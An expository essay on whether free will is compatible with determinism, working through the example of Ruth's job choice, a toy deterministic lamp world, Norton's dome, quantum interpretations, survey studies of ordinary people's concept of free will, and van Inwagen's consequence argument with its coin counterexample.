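# Compatibilism and whether "free will" adds anything to a physical description of what people do

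## What would it mean for physics to settle what you do?

Free will is the control that people ordinarily think they have over their actions when they choose between options. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether anyone has it, and much of the argument is about whether people could have free will if the past and the laws of nature left them only one thing to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), the ancient Stoics believed that causes fix every human choice, but that a choice is still "up to us" when it comes about through our own view of the options. The Epicureans disagreed about the physics and proposed that atoms sometimes swerve from their paths. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Hobbes and Hume took a position close to the Stoics', and Reid and Kant opposed it.

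The word "determinism" entered this debate only in the nineteenth century, according to Campbell, Mickelson and White (2023) in *A Companion to Free Will*. Since about 1965, philosophers have mostly asked whether people could act freely if determinism were true, and left it to others to say whether it is. Compatibilists answer that people could. Some critics reply that if a physical account of what people do is complete, "free will" has nothing left to describe. Others reply that compatibilists have quietly changed what the term means.

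Suppose Ruth, an accountant, has two job offers. One is from the hospital in the town where she and her father live, and the other is from a bank three hours away that pays a fifth more. She spends an evening deciding, makes a list, rings a friend, and then emails the hospital to accept. It seems to her that she could just as well have accepted the bank's offer. Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, includes a similar choice, which job to apply for, among those that people think are up to them. If the arrangement of every particle and field a century before Ruth's birth, together with the laws of nature, already fixed that email, did she choose freely?

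### Determinism, exactly

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains, "fixes" means logical entailment, so a full description of the state and a full statement of the laws together imply every later state, as axioms imply a theorem. The state has to cover the whole world. If the light of a bright star keeps someone out on her doorstep tonight, the state of the solar system a month ago did not fix that she would stay there, because the light had not yet reached the solar system.

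A world small enough to run by hand makes the definition easier to grasp. It contains three lamps, each on (1) or off (0), and time passes in ticks. In state 100, only the first lamp is on. Under the world's only law, at each tick the first lamp takes the second's previous value, the second takes the third's previous value, and the third is on if exactly one of the first two was on, and off otherwise.

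Start from 100. The second lamp was off, so the first is now off. The third was off, so the second is off. Exactly one of the first two was on, so the third is on, and the new state is 001. Going on in the same way:

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 100 | 001 | 010 | 101 | 011 | 111 | 110 | 100 |

After seven ticks the lamps are back where they began, and the cycle repeats forever. The one state missing from the table, 000, never changes. From any state, the law allows exactly one continuation.

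Philosophers often restate this in terms of possible worlds, here meaning complete histories that obey the laws. According to *Laws of Physics* (2023), a theory is deterministic if any two of its possible worlds that agree at one time agree at all times. The lamp law has eight possible worlds, one for each starting state, and no two are ever in the same state at the same tick. The law also determines earlier states from later ones. For example, only 101 leads to 011. Many physical theories are similar in that, if they are deterministic, the present determines the past as well as the future.

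There are eight histories here rather than one because determinism leaves the starting state open. The much stronger thesis that the laws allow only one history is called "strong determinism", and the worry about Ruth does not require it.

The law could instead let the third lamp come on or stay off with even odds when exactly one of the first two was on. The state after 100 could then be 001 or 000. Two histories that are identical at tick 0 can differ at tick 1, so a world with this law is indeterministic.

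Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall (2025), in *Deterministic Theories*, trace a weakness in the possible-worlds definition to the word "agree". If two identical particles, one on the left and one on the right, swap places, philosophers dispute whether the result is a different world, and whether determinism holds can depend on the answer. The swap hardly matters for Ruth, because exchanging identical particles would not change which employer received her email. Halvorson and colleagues prefer to treat determinism as a mathematical property of a particular theory, which anyone can check once the theory is precise enough. Their proposal does show, though, that a physicist who proves a theory deterministic must also assume that the theory is true and leaves nothing out before concluding that the world is deterministic.

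### Causation, prediction and fate

Determinism differs from the claim that every event has a cause, though people often state it that way. In the lamp world with the chancy law, the lit first lamp doesn't guarantee that the third will come on, but plausibly causes it to when it does. So every event might have a cause in a world where determinism is false. In the original lamp world, the state at tick 5 fixes the state at tick 2, but hardly anyone would say the later state causes the earlier one.

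Everyday causes also don't guarantee their effects in the way determinism requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer because the football is starting. That is enough to send him there only if nothing intervenes, such as a phone call with terrible news or an asteroid about to hit the house. His thirst and his memory of pleasant Saturdays also look like his reasons for getting up, and few people feel threatened by having reasons. But if the state of the world in 1900 and the laws together entail his trip to the fridge, the trip was settled before Ted existed.

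Determinism is also different from predictability. Suppose a billiard table has a rounded obstacle in the middle, no friction and perfectly elastic bounces. Its laws are deterministic, yet two shots that differ very slightly will be in quite different places after several bounces off the obstacle, so a player who measures the first shot with the slightest error soon can't predict where the ball will be. This sensitivity is characteristic of what mathematicians call chaos. Conversely, on the usual reading of quantum theory nothing fixes when a given radium atom will decay, yet physicists predict half-lives very precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* stresses that determinism is a thesis about what kind of laws a world has. It doesn't imply that anyone could know those laws or calculate with them. Laplace's demon, the imagined intellect that knows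 the whole state of the world and works out the rest, illustrates determinism but isn't part of its definition. So neither a friend's correct guess on Wednesday that Ruth would pick the hospital nor everyone's astonishment at her choice would be evidence about whether determinism is true.

Fatalism is the claim that the outcome will be the same whatever you do. If Ruth were fated to work at the hospital, she would end up there even if she had written to the bank, because the message would go astray or the bank would withdraw its offer. Determinism doesn't imply this. A lamp world in state 101 changes to 011, and one in state 100 changes to 001, so a different present leads to a different future. In the same way, a different email on Thursday would have led to a different Monday. If determinism is true, Ruth's weighing of the salary against her father's company is one of the steps by which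 the past leads to the hospital job, and she would not have ended up in that job without some step like it. The ancient "idle argument", which concludes that deliberation is pointless, depends on treating determinism as if it were fatalism.

### Whether the world is deterministic

Newton's mechanics, the theory that inspired Laplace, has exceptions to determinism, though most people think of it as perfectly deterministic. In 1992 Xia proved that the gravity of just five bodies can accelerate an object so much that it escapes to infinity in a finite time. Newton's laws also hold with time reversed, so they allow a "space invader", an object that arrives from infinity although nothing in the earlier state of the world determined that it would. And when three identical point particles collide at the same instant, the laws allow them to fly apart in many different directions.

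The neatest exception is a dome that the philosopher John Norton described in 2003. The dome is frictionless, and a ball rests on its top. Norton chose the curve so that the force drawing the ball down the slope is, in suitable units, the square root of its distance *r* from the top. Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, then becomes

*r*″ = √*r*

where *r*″ is the ball's acceleration. One solution is *r* = 0 for all time: the ball stays put. In another the ball sits still until some moment *T*, and from then on *r* = (*t* − *T*)⁴/144. Differentiating that expression twice gives (*t* − *T*)²/12, which is exactly the square root of (*t* − *T*)⁴/144, so the motion obeys the law at every instant. *T* can be any moment, and the ball can slide in any direction. One starting state and one law therefore have infinitely many continuations. Some philosophers answer that so peculiar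 a dome does not count as a Newtonian system.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous rather than made of molecules. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by an AI system and verified by proof-checking software, that a fluid which starts at rest under a smooth force can develop unbounded speed in a finite time. Norton's ball has more than one possible future, whereas these equations have no smooth solution past that time. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so the proof shows a limit of the continuous description and leaves open whether the motion of the molecules is deterministic.

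All these cases rely on idealisations such as infinite space, unlimited speeds, point particles or perfect continuity. Recognisable physics that uses none of these is hard to find, so relying on them is not a good reason to dismiss the cases. Determinism fares better in special relativity than in Newtonian physics, because the speed limit rules out "space invaders", particles that arrive from infinitely far away in a finite time. It fares worse in general relativity, where some solutions contain "naked" singularities, places where the theory breaks down, visible to the rest of the universe, and from which anything might emerge.

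Whether quantum mechanics is deterministic depends on how it is interpreted, though many people believe it refuted determinism a century ago. On the textbook account, the wave function, which represents the state of a system, changes smoothly and deterministically under Schrödinger's equation until somebody makes a measurement. Then it jumps at random to one of the possible results, and the theory supplies only the probabilities. Other versions have no random jump. In the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs, each in its own branch of reality, and Schrödinger's equation always holds. In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles have definite positions at all times and the wave function guides them by a second deterministic law. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, explain that this theory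 still yields the textbook predictions because nobody can find out where the particles are more precisely than the textbook probabilities allow. A serious weakness of the theory is that its supporters have yet to produce an equivalent of the quantum field theories on which particle physics rests, and one well-known attempt, by John Bell, is not deterministic.

Physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics. In 2025 *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers, most of them physicists. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that 36 per cent favoured the textbook (or "Copenhagen") interpretation, 15 per cent many worlds and 7 per cent Bohm's theory. The last two, the deterministic options, total 22 per cent. Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct.

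Nobody knows whether determinism is true, but the exact answer may matter less for Ruth than it seems. Suppose the only exception to determinism were a particle that popped into existence once every thousand years, somewhere within a thousand light-years of her. Determinism would be false, but her situation on Thursday evening would be the same.

### Why compatibilism does not wait on physics

Compatibilism is a claim about what would follow if determinism were true. Compatibilists need not believe that the world is deterministic, just as someone who says a vegetarian can be a good butcher need not believe that any butcher is a vegetarian. If physicists established that quantum jumps are random, compatibilists would not have to change their view. Neither would incompatibilists, who hold that if determinism is true, nobody has free will. In the introduction to the podcast episode *Gregg Caruso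 on Living Well Without Free Will* (Carroll 2026), the physicist Sean Carroll calls determinism and free will "two completely different questions" and says that a person may combine either answer to one with either answer to the other.

Randomness would not establish free will on its own. Allori and Bricmont present the familiar argument against free will as three premises: determinism is true; people act freely only if they control what they do; and if determinism is true, they have no such control. Quantum randomness would make the first premise false and so stop the argument, but it would not show that anyone has control. If a random event in Ruth's brain tipped her towards the hospital, she had no more control over that event than over the laws of motion. Compatibilists instead dispute the third premise, that determinism rules out control.

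### How a decision relates to the particles

Determinism links the state of the world at one time to its state at another. A different relation, which philosophers call supervenience, links Ruth's decision to what the particles are doing while she makes it. A set of properties A supervenes on a set B if, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience*, "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". In the lamp world, the number of lit lamps supervenes on the state, because the number cannot change unless some lamp changes. The state can differ without the number differing, since 100 and 001 both have one lamp lit.

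Whether a fact supervenes on the physical facts depends on which physical facts are included. If a forger copies an El Greco down to the last molecule, the two canvases match in every physical detail, but one is still a forgery because El Greco did not paint it. Being a genuine El Greco therefore does not supervene on the canvas alone, though it may well supervene on the canvas together with its physical history. Likewise, an actress who types Ruth's email on stage has not accepted a job, even if her fingers move in the same way. Plausibly, what Ruth decided supervenes on the physical state of the whole world, including its past, so no world could match ours in every physical respect and contain a Ruth who chose the bank.

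Supervenience neither implies determinism nor follows from it. Under the chancy lamp law, the number of lit lamps still supervenes on the state, even though the current state doesn't determine the next one. Most parties to the debate about free will can accept supervenience, but they disagree about what words like "decision" and "free" then add to a physical description.

### The main positions

Compatibilists hold that free will and determinism can both be true. Most also hold that people have free will, and that Ruth therefore probably exercised it on Thursday. List, a prominent defender today, reconciles free will with determinism in *Why Free Will Is Real* by arguing that physics describes one level of reality, while people and their choices belong to another.

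Libertarianism about free will, which is unrelated to the political movement, holds that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, so determinism is false. Its best-known representative is the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen. On this view, Ruth accepted the hospital's offer freely only if, when she chose, the past and the laws of nature left open that she would write to the bank instead.

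Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has the kind of free will that would make people deserve blame or praise. Some, such as the philosopher Derk Pereboom, argue that this holds whether or not determinism is true, because neither determining causes nor random events would make us the source of our actions. Gregg Caruso, whose book *How to Live Well Without Free Will* appeared in 2026, defends the same conclusion under the name "hard incompatibilism". Caruso does not deny that people make choices, including good ones. He mainly objects to the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for their choices.

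## What do people mean by "free will"?

In everyday English, people seldom use the words "free will" except in the phrase "of one's own free will". Van Inwagen points this out in the lecture that opens Jansen and Näger's *Peter van Inwagen* (2018). A lawyer who asks whether you signed a contract of your own free will wants to know whether anybody threatened you into it. Everyone understands the question and agrees that the answer is sometimes yes.

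On its own, "free will" is a technical term of philosophy that van Inwagen thinks reached common speech through theology. The devil in the film *The Devil's Advocate* uses the philosophers' term when he complains about free will, because a man who has sold his soul might still repent on his deathbed. So do people who ask how anyone could have free will if God foresees everything, if Laplace's demon could calculate every movement in advance, or if, as Benjamin Libet's experiments seem to show, the brain prepares a movement before the person consciously decides to make it. None of these questions is about whether someone acted under threat.

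Nobody threatened Ruth either, so in the lawyer's sense she accepted the hospital's offer of her own free will. That would still be true even if the state of the world a century before her birth had determined every keystroke of her email. Someone who knows this and still wonders whether physics leaves her any free will must mean something else by "free will".

### Doing what you want, with nothing in the way

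Hobbes and Hume proposed a meaning fairly close to the everyday one. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes wrote that a man is free when he finds "no stop" in doing what he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) divides this into acting on one's own wants and having nothing get in the way. Hume's version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will*, also covers not acting. He defined liberty as a "power of acting or of not acting", depending on what the will settles on, and thought that everyone who is not "a prisoner and in chains" has it.

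Determinism is compatible with this kind of liberty. Even if the past determined both that Ruth wants the hospital job and that she acts on that desire, she would still face no obstacle.

The definition does not exactly match "of one's own free will". Hobbes held that people who act from fear act freely, such as a man who throws his goods into the sea because he is afraid the ship will sink. By the same reasoning, someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint acts freely, because he wants to hand it over when a gun is pointed at him, but no court would agree that he gave the money of his own free will. Later compatibilists in this tradition mostly used compulsion as their standard example of an impediment.

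A more serious problem is that Hobbes's definition is too easy to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a woman with a psychosis that causes full hallucinations. If she hallucinates flames in her kitchen and runs out into traffic, she wants to run and nothing stops her, but it would be strange to say that she ran of her own free will. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, someone brainwashes a woman named Allison while she naps so that she wakes up wanting to walk her dog, and then she walks it.

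In both examples the problem arises before the woman has the want, but the definition covers only what happens between having a want and acting on it. To exclude these cases, a philosopher has to add a condition about where the want came from or what else the person could have done.

### Three technical meanings

Philosophers now use "free will" in at least three ways.

**The ability to do otherwise.** A person acts freely if she is able to do something else instead. According to van Inwagen, almost all philosophers writing in English meant this by "free will" from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s. The pianist Grigory Sokolov, stranded on an island with no piano, is able to play the piano in one sense of "able" and unable in another. Van Inwagen identifies the sense he means by asking what a person is in a position to promise. Sokolov can't promise a fellow castaway a recital this evening,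 so in this sense he is unable to play. A loan officer who would lose her job for approving your loan is able to approve it, because she only has to sign the form. If Ruth had this ability on Thursday evening, she was able to accept the hospital's offer and able to accept the bank's, but that doesn't mean she was able to accept both.

In the **sourcehood** sense, a person acts freely if she is the source of what she does. When you pick up a cup of coffee, you produce the movement, whereas your heartbeat just happens to you. Some philosophers also require her to be the *ultimate* source of her act, which means that something necessary for the act must begin with her and that no earlier conditions were enough to bring the act about.

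The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers define free will as the strongest kind of control a person needs in order to be morally responsible, "whatever that turns out to be". Being responsible here means deserving blame for doing wrong, or praise for doing more than others could reasonably expect.

Four cases show how far these meanings agree with one another and with ordinary speech.

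| | Able to do otherwise? | Source of the act? | Control that responsibility requires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robbery victim hands over his wallet | Yes, at a terrible risk | Yes, he decides to do it | Probably |
| A sleepwalker goes out of the front door | No | No | No |
| An addict buys another dose | Only if he can resist the craving | Disputed | Disputed |
| Ruth accepts the hospital's offer | Yes, unless determinism prevents it | Yes, but perhaps not the ultimate source | Yes, unless determinism prevents it |

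The robbery victim is the standard example of a man who does not act of his own free will, yet he probably has free will in all three technical senses. He could refuse and risk being shot. Contributors to Nautilus observe that such a victim, looking back, will not think "I could have done otherwise", but he presumably means that he had no sane alternative. Nobody blames him, but that is because handing over a wallet to save your life isn't wrong. If the robber had ordered him to shoot a passer-by, people would ask whether he ought to have refused, and that question would be pointless if he had no control over what he did.

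A sleepwalker who turned right at a gate might have turned left. But she didn't have the ability to do otherwise, any more than a coin has the ability to land tails, because she was in no condition to choose.

Whether the addict could have done otherwise depends on facts about addiction. He couldn't if no effort would have overcome the craving, but he could if it was only very strong. Whether he is the source of the purchase depends on whether a craving he wants to be rid of counts as *his* in the way that matters. Someone might hold him responsible for starting on the drug even if he can no longer stop. *Conceptualizations of Addiction and Moral Responsibility* reports that lay people seem to associate addiction with a loss of free will.

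Ruth's case is the only one where the question of free will depends entirely on determinism. She is awake and sane, nobody is threatening her, and she isn't acting on a craving. If she lacks free will, it must be for a reason that applies to everybody.

Whether a philosopher counts as a compatibilist can also depend on the definition of "free will." John Martin Fischer holds that determinism would take away the ability to do otherwise but would leave people with the control that responsibility requires. He therefore counts as an incompatibilist if "free will" means that ability and as a compatibilist if it means that control. Van Inwagen thinks "free will" means whatever a given philosopher says it means, and would rather state the problem without the term.

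### What ordinary speakers say

Many writers on free will claim to describe what people already mean by the term, and don't think they are free to choose a definition. Psychologists and philosophers have tested such claims by asking people.

Monroe and Malle (2009), in *From Uncaused Will to Conscious Choice*, asked students at the University of Oregon to explain in a few lines what it means to have free will. Of the 180 whose answers they could classify, 65 per cent mentioned making a choice or decision, 33 per cent doing what you want, and 29 per cent being free of internal or external constraints. Two per cent wrote that free will doesn't exist. Only one student described anything like an uncaused will, which scientists who call free will an illusion often assume everybody believes in.

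People answering an open question mention only what they think of writing down, so Monroe and Malle also told the students that neuroscientists claim that neural impulses cause all our behaviour and that free will is "a false impression". Of the 175 who replied, 49 per cent rejected this, 26 per cent accepted it and 25 per cent wavered. Of the 94 who gave a counterargument, just over half simply insisted that people choose.

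Monroe and Malle found no sign that the students thought the will stood outside the causal order, but the students' answers support this somewhat less well than Monroe and Malle suggest. About one in seven of those who disputed the neuroscientists' claim said that something else, such as the mind or the will, causes the neural impulses, which sounds a good deal like a will outside the brain. Monroe and Malle also count the students who accepted the claim as likely compatibilists, which is odd, since the claim was that free will is an illusion.

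Other evidence suggests that people care about the kind of cause. In *What does "free will" mean?* (2025), researchers gave 197 Americans five stories in which something outside a person's control shaped what the person did. Most participants said the person had free will when the influence was preferences, genetic traits, brain function or advertising. Most said the person lacked free will when the influence was a drug that makes people comply with orders. This counts against the biologist Robert Sapolsky's claim that free will would require complete independence from influences we don't control. Similarly, *Freedom from what?* (Simmons, Rehren and colleagues, 2022) found that the vast majority of participants distinguished causes that constrain a person from causes that do not.

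But an influence on what someone does may still leave other outcomes possible, while determinism allows only one. To find out what people think about determinism itself, researchers have to describe it to them.

### Asking about a deterministic universe

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) told undergraduates at the University of Utah about two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens. If John decides to have French fries at lunch, he had to make that decision, given everything that happened before it. In Universe B, the same is true of everything except human decisions, so when Mary chooses fries, she could have chosen something different. More than 90 per cent of the students thought that Universe B was more like our own.

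Some students then had to say whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. Others read about Bill, a man in Universe A who sets up a device that burns down his house and kills his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72 per cent said that Bill was fully morally responsible. The two majority answers contradict each other, because if nobody in Universe A can be fully morally responsible, Bill can't be.

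Nichols and Knobe suspected that the longer story had made readers forget which universe Bill lived in. They tried a version with only one sentence about him stabbing his family, and 50 per cent still thought he could be fully responsible, compared with about 14 per cent when the question was abstract. They propose that most people hold an incompatibilist theory, but that anger at a particular murderer overrides it. The figures alone don't show whether the anger distorts people's judgement or whether a specific case lets them see what they really think.

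*For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 5,268 people in twenty countries, who each read one of two stories in a local language. About half read a version of Bill's story, in which he kills his family with a bomb in a universe where earlier events bring about everything. The rest read about Martin, who is wondering whether to kill a friend. Scientists have secretly put a chip in his brain and will use it to make him kill the friend if he decides not to. Martin decides on his own to kill the friend, and the scientists never use the chip.

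Martin was going to kill his friend whatever he decided, but 82 per cent of people said that he acted freely, compared with 47 per cent for Bill. It seems that many people think someone can act freely without having an alternative, so long as the decision starts with him. This fits the view that free will is a matter of sourcehood better than the view that it requires the ability to do otherwise. The comparison is rough, because the stories also differ in length and in the killer's motive. The pattern was also much weaker in Asia, and people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Indonesia were about equally likely to say that each man acted freely.

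Participants also rated how much each killer deserved blame, from 1 to 7. Bill's average was 4.67, clearly above the midpoint, although fewer than half had said that he acted freely. Simmons and colleagues also found that many people ascribe responsibility without freedom. Many people therefore seem willing to blame someone they don't regard as free, which is awkward for anyone who defines free will as the control that responsibility requires and takes that to be the ordinary meaning.

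### Do people understand the question?

Almost a third of those who read Bill's story, 31 per cent, failed a check on whether they had understood it. They denied that earlier events had brought about the murder, which the story had told them outright. Hannikainen and colleagues left these people out of the main analysis. Stricter checks find far more confusion. The percentages of participants who failed three of them, in the first of two studies by Nadelhoffer and colleagues, appear in *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?*:

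- 57 per cent let chance back into the deterministic story;
- 91 per cent treated the character's thoughts and wants as making no difference to what he did;
- 90 per cent treated the outcome as bound to happen whatever he did.

If people reject free will in Universe A because they take it for a world where nothing they think or want matters, they are responding to fatalism, and their answers are no evidence that they would reject free will under determinism. But when nine in ten people fail a test for this mistake, the test may be at fault.

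Joshua Knobe and the philosopher Samuel Murray discussed online in 2025 how to interpret these results. In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) writes that people deny that anyone's actions in a deterministic universe would depend on their beliefs and values, yet agree that a computer's output there would depend on its data and code. He takes these answers at face value and thinks most people believe that human action works quite differently from a machine, so that determinism would disrupt human action but not the machine. Murray replied that some participants say both that a person will act in a certain way no matter what and that there was a slight chance of a different choice. He infers that people who have never studied philosophy may have no concept of determinism. Knobe answered that they have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, but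 are not bothered by the conflict. Both agreed that inconsistent answers alone cannot settle which interpretation is right.

People may also adjust their answers to reach the conclusion they like. In *Forget the Folk*, some participants read an argument for determinism and others read an argument for indeterminism. The first group was more likely to call determinism compatible with free will than incompatible, while the second group was more likely to call it incompatible. This is what you would expect if people wanted to keep free will and moral responsibility whether or not determinism is true.

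It is also unclear whether people share one ordinary concept of free will. *The weirdness of belief in free will* (Berniūnas et al., 2021) compared the English term with its nearest equivalents in four other languages. The Lithuanian term referred to the same concept, but the Chinese, Hindi and Mongolian terms did not. In the research the paper reviewed, 91 per cent of participants came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Lam and Yeung's *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants. It found some preliminary support for the view that people think of free will in psychological terms, as choosing without constraint, but found the evidence on determinism inconclusive.

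### What a count of opinions can settle

David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers found that about 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent libertarianism and 11 per cent the view that there is no free will. The survey did not define "free will", so two philosophers who disagree only about the use of the term could have chosen different answers, as Fischer's case shows.

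Surveys matter when an argument depends on what people mean by "free will". Sceptics often argue that people take free will to be an uncaused power, that science has found no such power, and that free will is therefore an illusion. If people mostly mean choosing as they wish without constraint, the first premise is false and the argument fails, even if the science is right. A compatibilist who claims to defend the ordinary meaning of "free will" is also making a claim that surveys can test, and the 86 per cent who thought that nobody in Universe A could be fully responsible count against it. Monroe and Malle admit that what people believe about gold is of very little use to a chemist. They think free will is different, because a neuroscientist who claims that free will is the firing of some brain structure, or that it doesn't exist, has to be talking about the thing people had in mind.

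But knowing what people mean by "free will" doesn't establish whether it exists, just as a poll about the word "ghost" would tell you what to look for in a house but not whether the house had one. Even if every participant in every study had defined free will as the ability to do otherwise, that would not settle whether Ruth was able to write to the bank, given her past and the laws of nature just as they were.

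## If your act was determined, could you have done otherwise?

Classical compatibilists answer yes, because of what "could have" means. Hume and, in the twentieth century, A. J. Ayer took "Ruth could have written to the bank" to mean that she would have written to it if she had chosen to. Philosophers call this the conditional analysis.

Determinism does not conflict with a claim about what Ruth would have done had she chosen differently. Even if the actual past determined that she would email the hospital, a past in which she chose differently could have led to a different email. Analyzing ability this way also gives the right answer in easy cases. Had Ruth chosen to write to the bank, she would have done so, but had she chosen to fly there by flapping her arms, she would have stayed on the ground. So she was able to write to the bank and unable to fly there, whether or not determinism is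 true.

Critics objected that if determinism is true, the past fixed Ruth's choice as well as her email, so what a different choice would have led to is irrelevant. But the analysis failed because of a kind of example that doesn't involve determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, brings her two puppies, one blond and one black, and tells her to pick up whichever she pleases. She happily picks up the black one. It seems she could not have picked up the blond one, because she couldn't even have wanted to. Yet if she had wanted to, she would have done it, since in that case she would not have had the condition. The conditional analysis therefore wrongly implies that she was able to pick up the blond puppy.

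A compatibilist might add that the person must also have been able to *choose* the other option. But "able to choose" also needs an analysis, and if it means "would have chosen, had she chosen to choose", the same difficulty arises again.

Danielle's case refutes an analysis of "could have", but it doesn't refute compatibilism. Ruth has no condition that prevents her from wanting to work at a bank, and compatibilists may find a better way to say how she differs from Danielle. Incompatibilists, however, argue that no such account can succeed.

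### The consequence argument

Carl Ginet developed the argument first, in 1966, and van Inwagen gave it its best-known form in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). In outline, if determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. What happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws. So what follows from them, including what we are doing now, is not up to us either.

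This reasoning assumes that if you have no power over certain facts, you have no power over their consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a poker game in which Diamond Jim holds two pairs and Calamity Sam draws a straight flush. Jim has no power over Sam's cards or over the rule that a straight flush beats two pairs, so he has no power over the fact that Sam's hand beats his.

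Van Inwagen turned the idea into a formal rule, using three pieces of notation:

- □*p* means that *p* is logically necessary.
- *p* → *q* means "if *p*, then *q*", in the thin sense that it is not the case that *p* is true and *q* false.
- N*p* means "*p*, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*".

He proposed two rules for reasoning with N:

- **Alpha:** from □*p*, infer N*p*.
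- **Beta:** from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

Let *H* be a complete and true description of the world at some time in the distant past, *L* all the laws of nature, and *P* the truth that Ruth accepted the hospital's offer.

| Line | Formula | Source | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((*H* & *L*) → *P*) | Determinism | The past and the laws together entail that Ruth accepted. |
| 2 | □(*H* → (*L* → *P*)) | Line 1, by logic | The past entails that, if the laws hold, she accepted. |
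| 3 | N(*H* → (*L* → *P*)) | Line 2, by Alpha | No one has a choice about that entailment. |
| 4 | N*H* | Premise | No one has a choice about the remote past. |
| 5 | N(*L* → *P*) | Lines 3 and 4, by Beta | No one has a choice about whether, if the laws hold, she accepted. |
| 6 | N*L* | Premise | No one has a choice about the laws. |
| 7 | N*P* | Lines 5 and 6, by Beta | No one, Ruth included, has or ever had a choice about whether she accepted. |

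The derivation applies to any true *P*, so if the argument works, determinism implies that nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

### Testing the steps

A compatibilist does not dispute lines 1 and 2. Line 1 states what determinism implies for Ruth, and the argument assumes determinism to see what follows. Line 2 rearranges line 1, since "if *A* and *B*, then *C*" is equivalent to "if *A*, then if *B*, then *C*". Alpha, which yields line 3, also looks safe, since nobody has a choice about, for example, whether seven is a prime number.

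The premises on lines 4 and 6 are weaker than they may look. Van Inwagen can agree that the universe might have begun differently or had other laws, because N concerns only whether anybody has a say in this. For the premise about the past, Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, uses a time "before anyone had any choice about anything", which rules out an earlier person's choice having helped to bring about the state of the world at that time.

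That leaves Beta, which separates the argument from a well-known fallacy. A fatalist concludes that it will necessarily rain tomorrow from two premises, "necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow" and "it is true that it will rain tomorrow". The conclusion does not follow, because only the link between the two statements is necessary. Beta differs because it requires that nobody has a choice about the starting fact as well as about the link. Van Inwagen supported Beta with examples. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether all life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether all life on earth ends.

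Some compatibilists replied in the 1970s and 1980s that Beta must be invalid because the conditional analysis is correct. On that analysis, both premises are true, because Ruth would have failed if she had tried to change the laws or the remote past, but the conclusion is false, because she would have succeeded if she had tried to write to the bank. Incompatibilists answered that Beta was more plausible than any compatibilist account of ability, and Danielle's case gave them good reason to say so.

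Michael Slote attacked the rule in another way. He argued that when people call something unavoidable, such as Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, they mean that it has nothing to do with their own agency. In his view, the argument starts from facts of that sort and illicitly applies the same word to a person's own acts, which do depend on her agency. If he is right, Jim's powerlessness over the cards is a poor guide to Ruth's relation to her email. But Slote's point concerns the ordinary use of "unavoidable", and an incompatibilist can define N precisely and ask whether Beta is valid on that definition.

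### The coin that nobody tossed

Beta is invalid on van Inwagen's original definition of having no choice. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Alpha and Beta together imply agglomeration, the principle that if nobody has a choice about *p* and nobody has a choice about *q*, then nobody has a choice about whether both are true. "If *p*, then if *q*, then both" is a truth of logic, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it. Applying Beta first with N*p* and then with N*q* gives N(*p* & *q*).

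They then described a coin that nobody tossed, although somebody could have. The coin did not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, nobody had a choice about its not landing tails. But somebody did have a choice about its landing neither way, because a toss would have made it land one way or the other. So agglomeration is false, and if Alpha is valid, Beta is not. Van Inwagen conceded the point.

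In 1987 David Widerker proposed a repair that keeps N as it is but changes the rule to require that *p* entail *q*, so that N*q* follows from N*p* and □(*p* → *q*). The consequence argument then starts from two premises, that no one has a choice about the past and the laws taken together, and that the past and the laws entail that Ruth accepted. It follows that no one has a choice about whether she accepted. The drawback is that the first premise now covers the past and the laws jointly, and the coin example shows that someone can have no choice about each of two facts separately and still have a choice about the pair.

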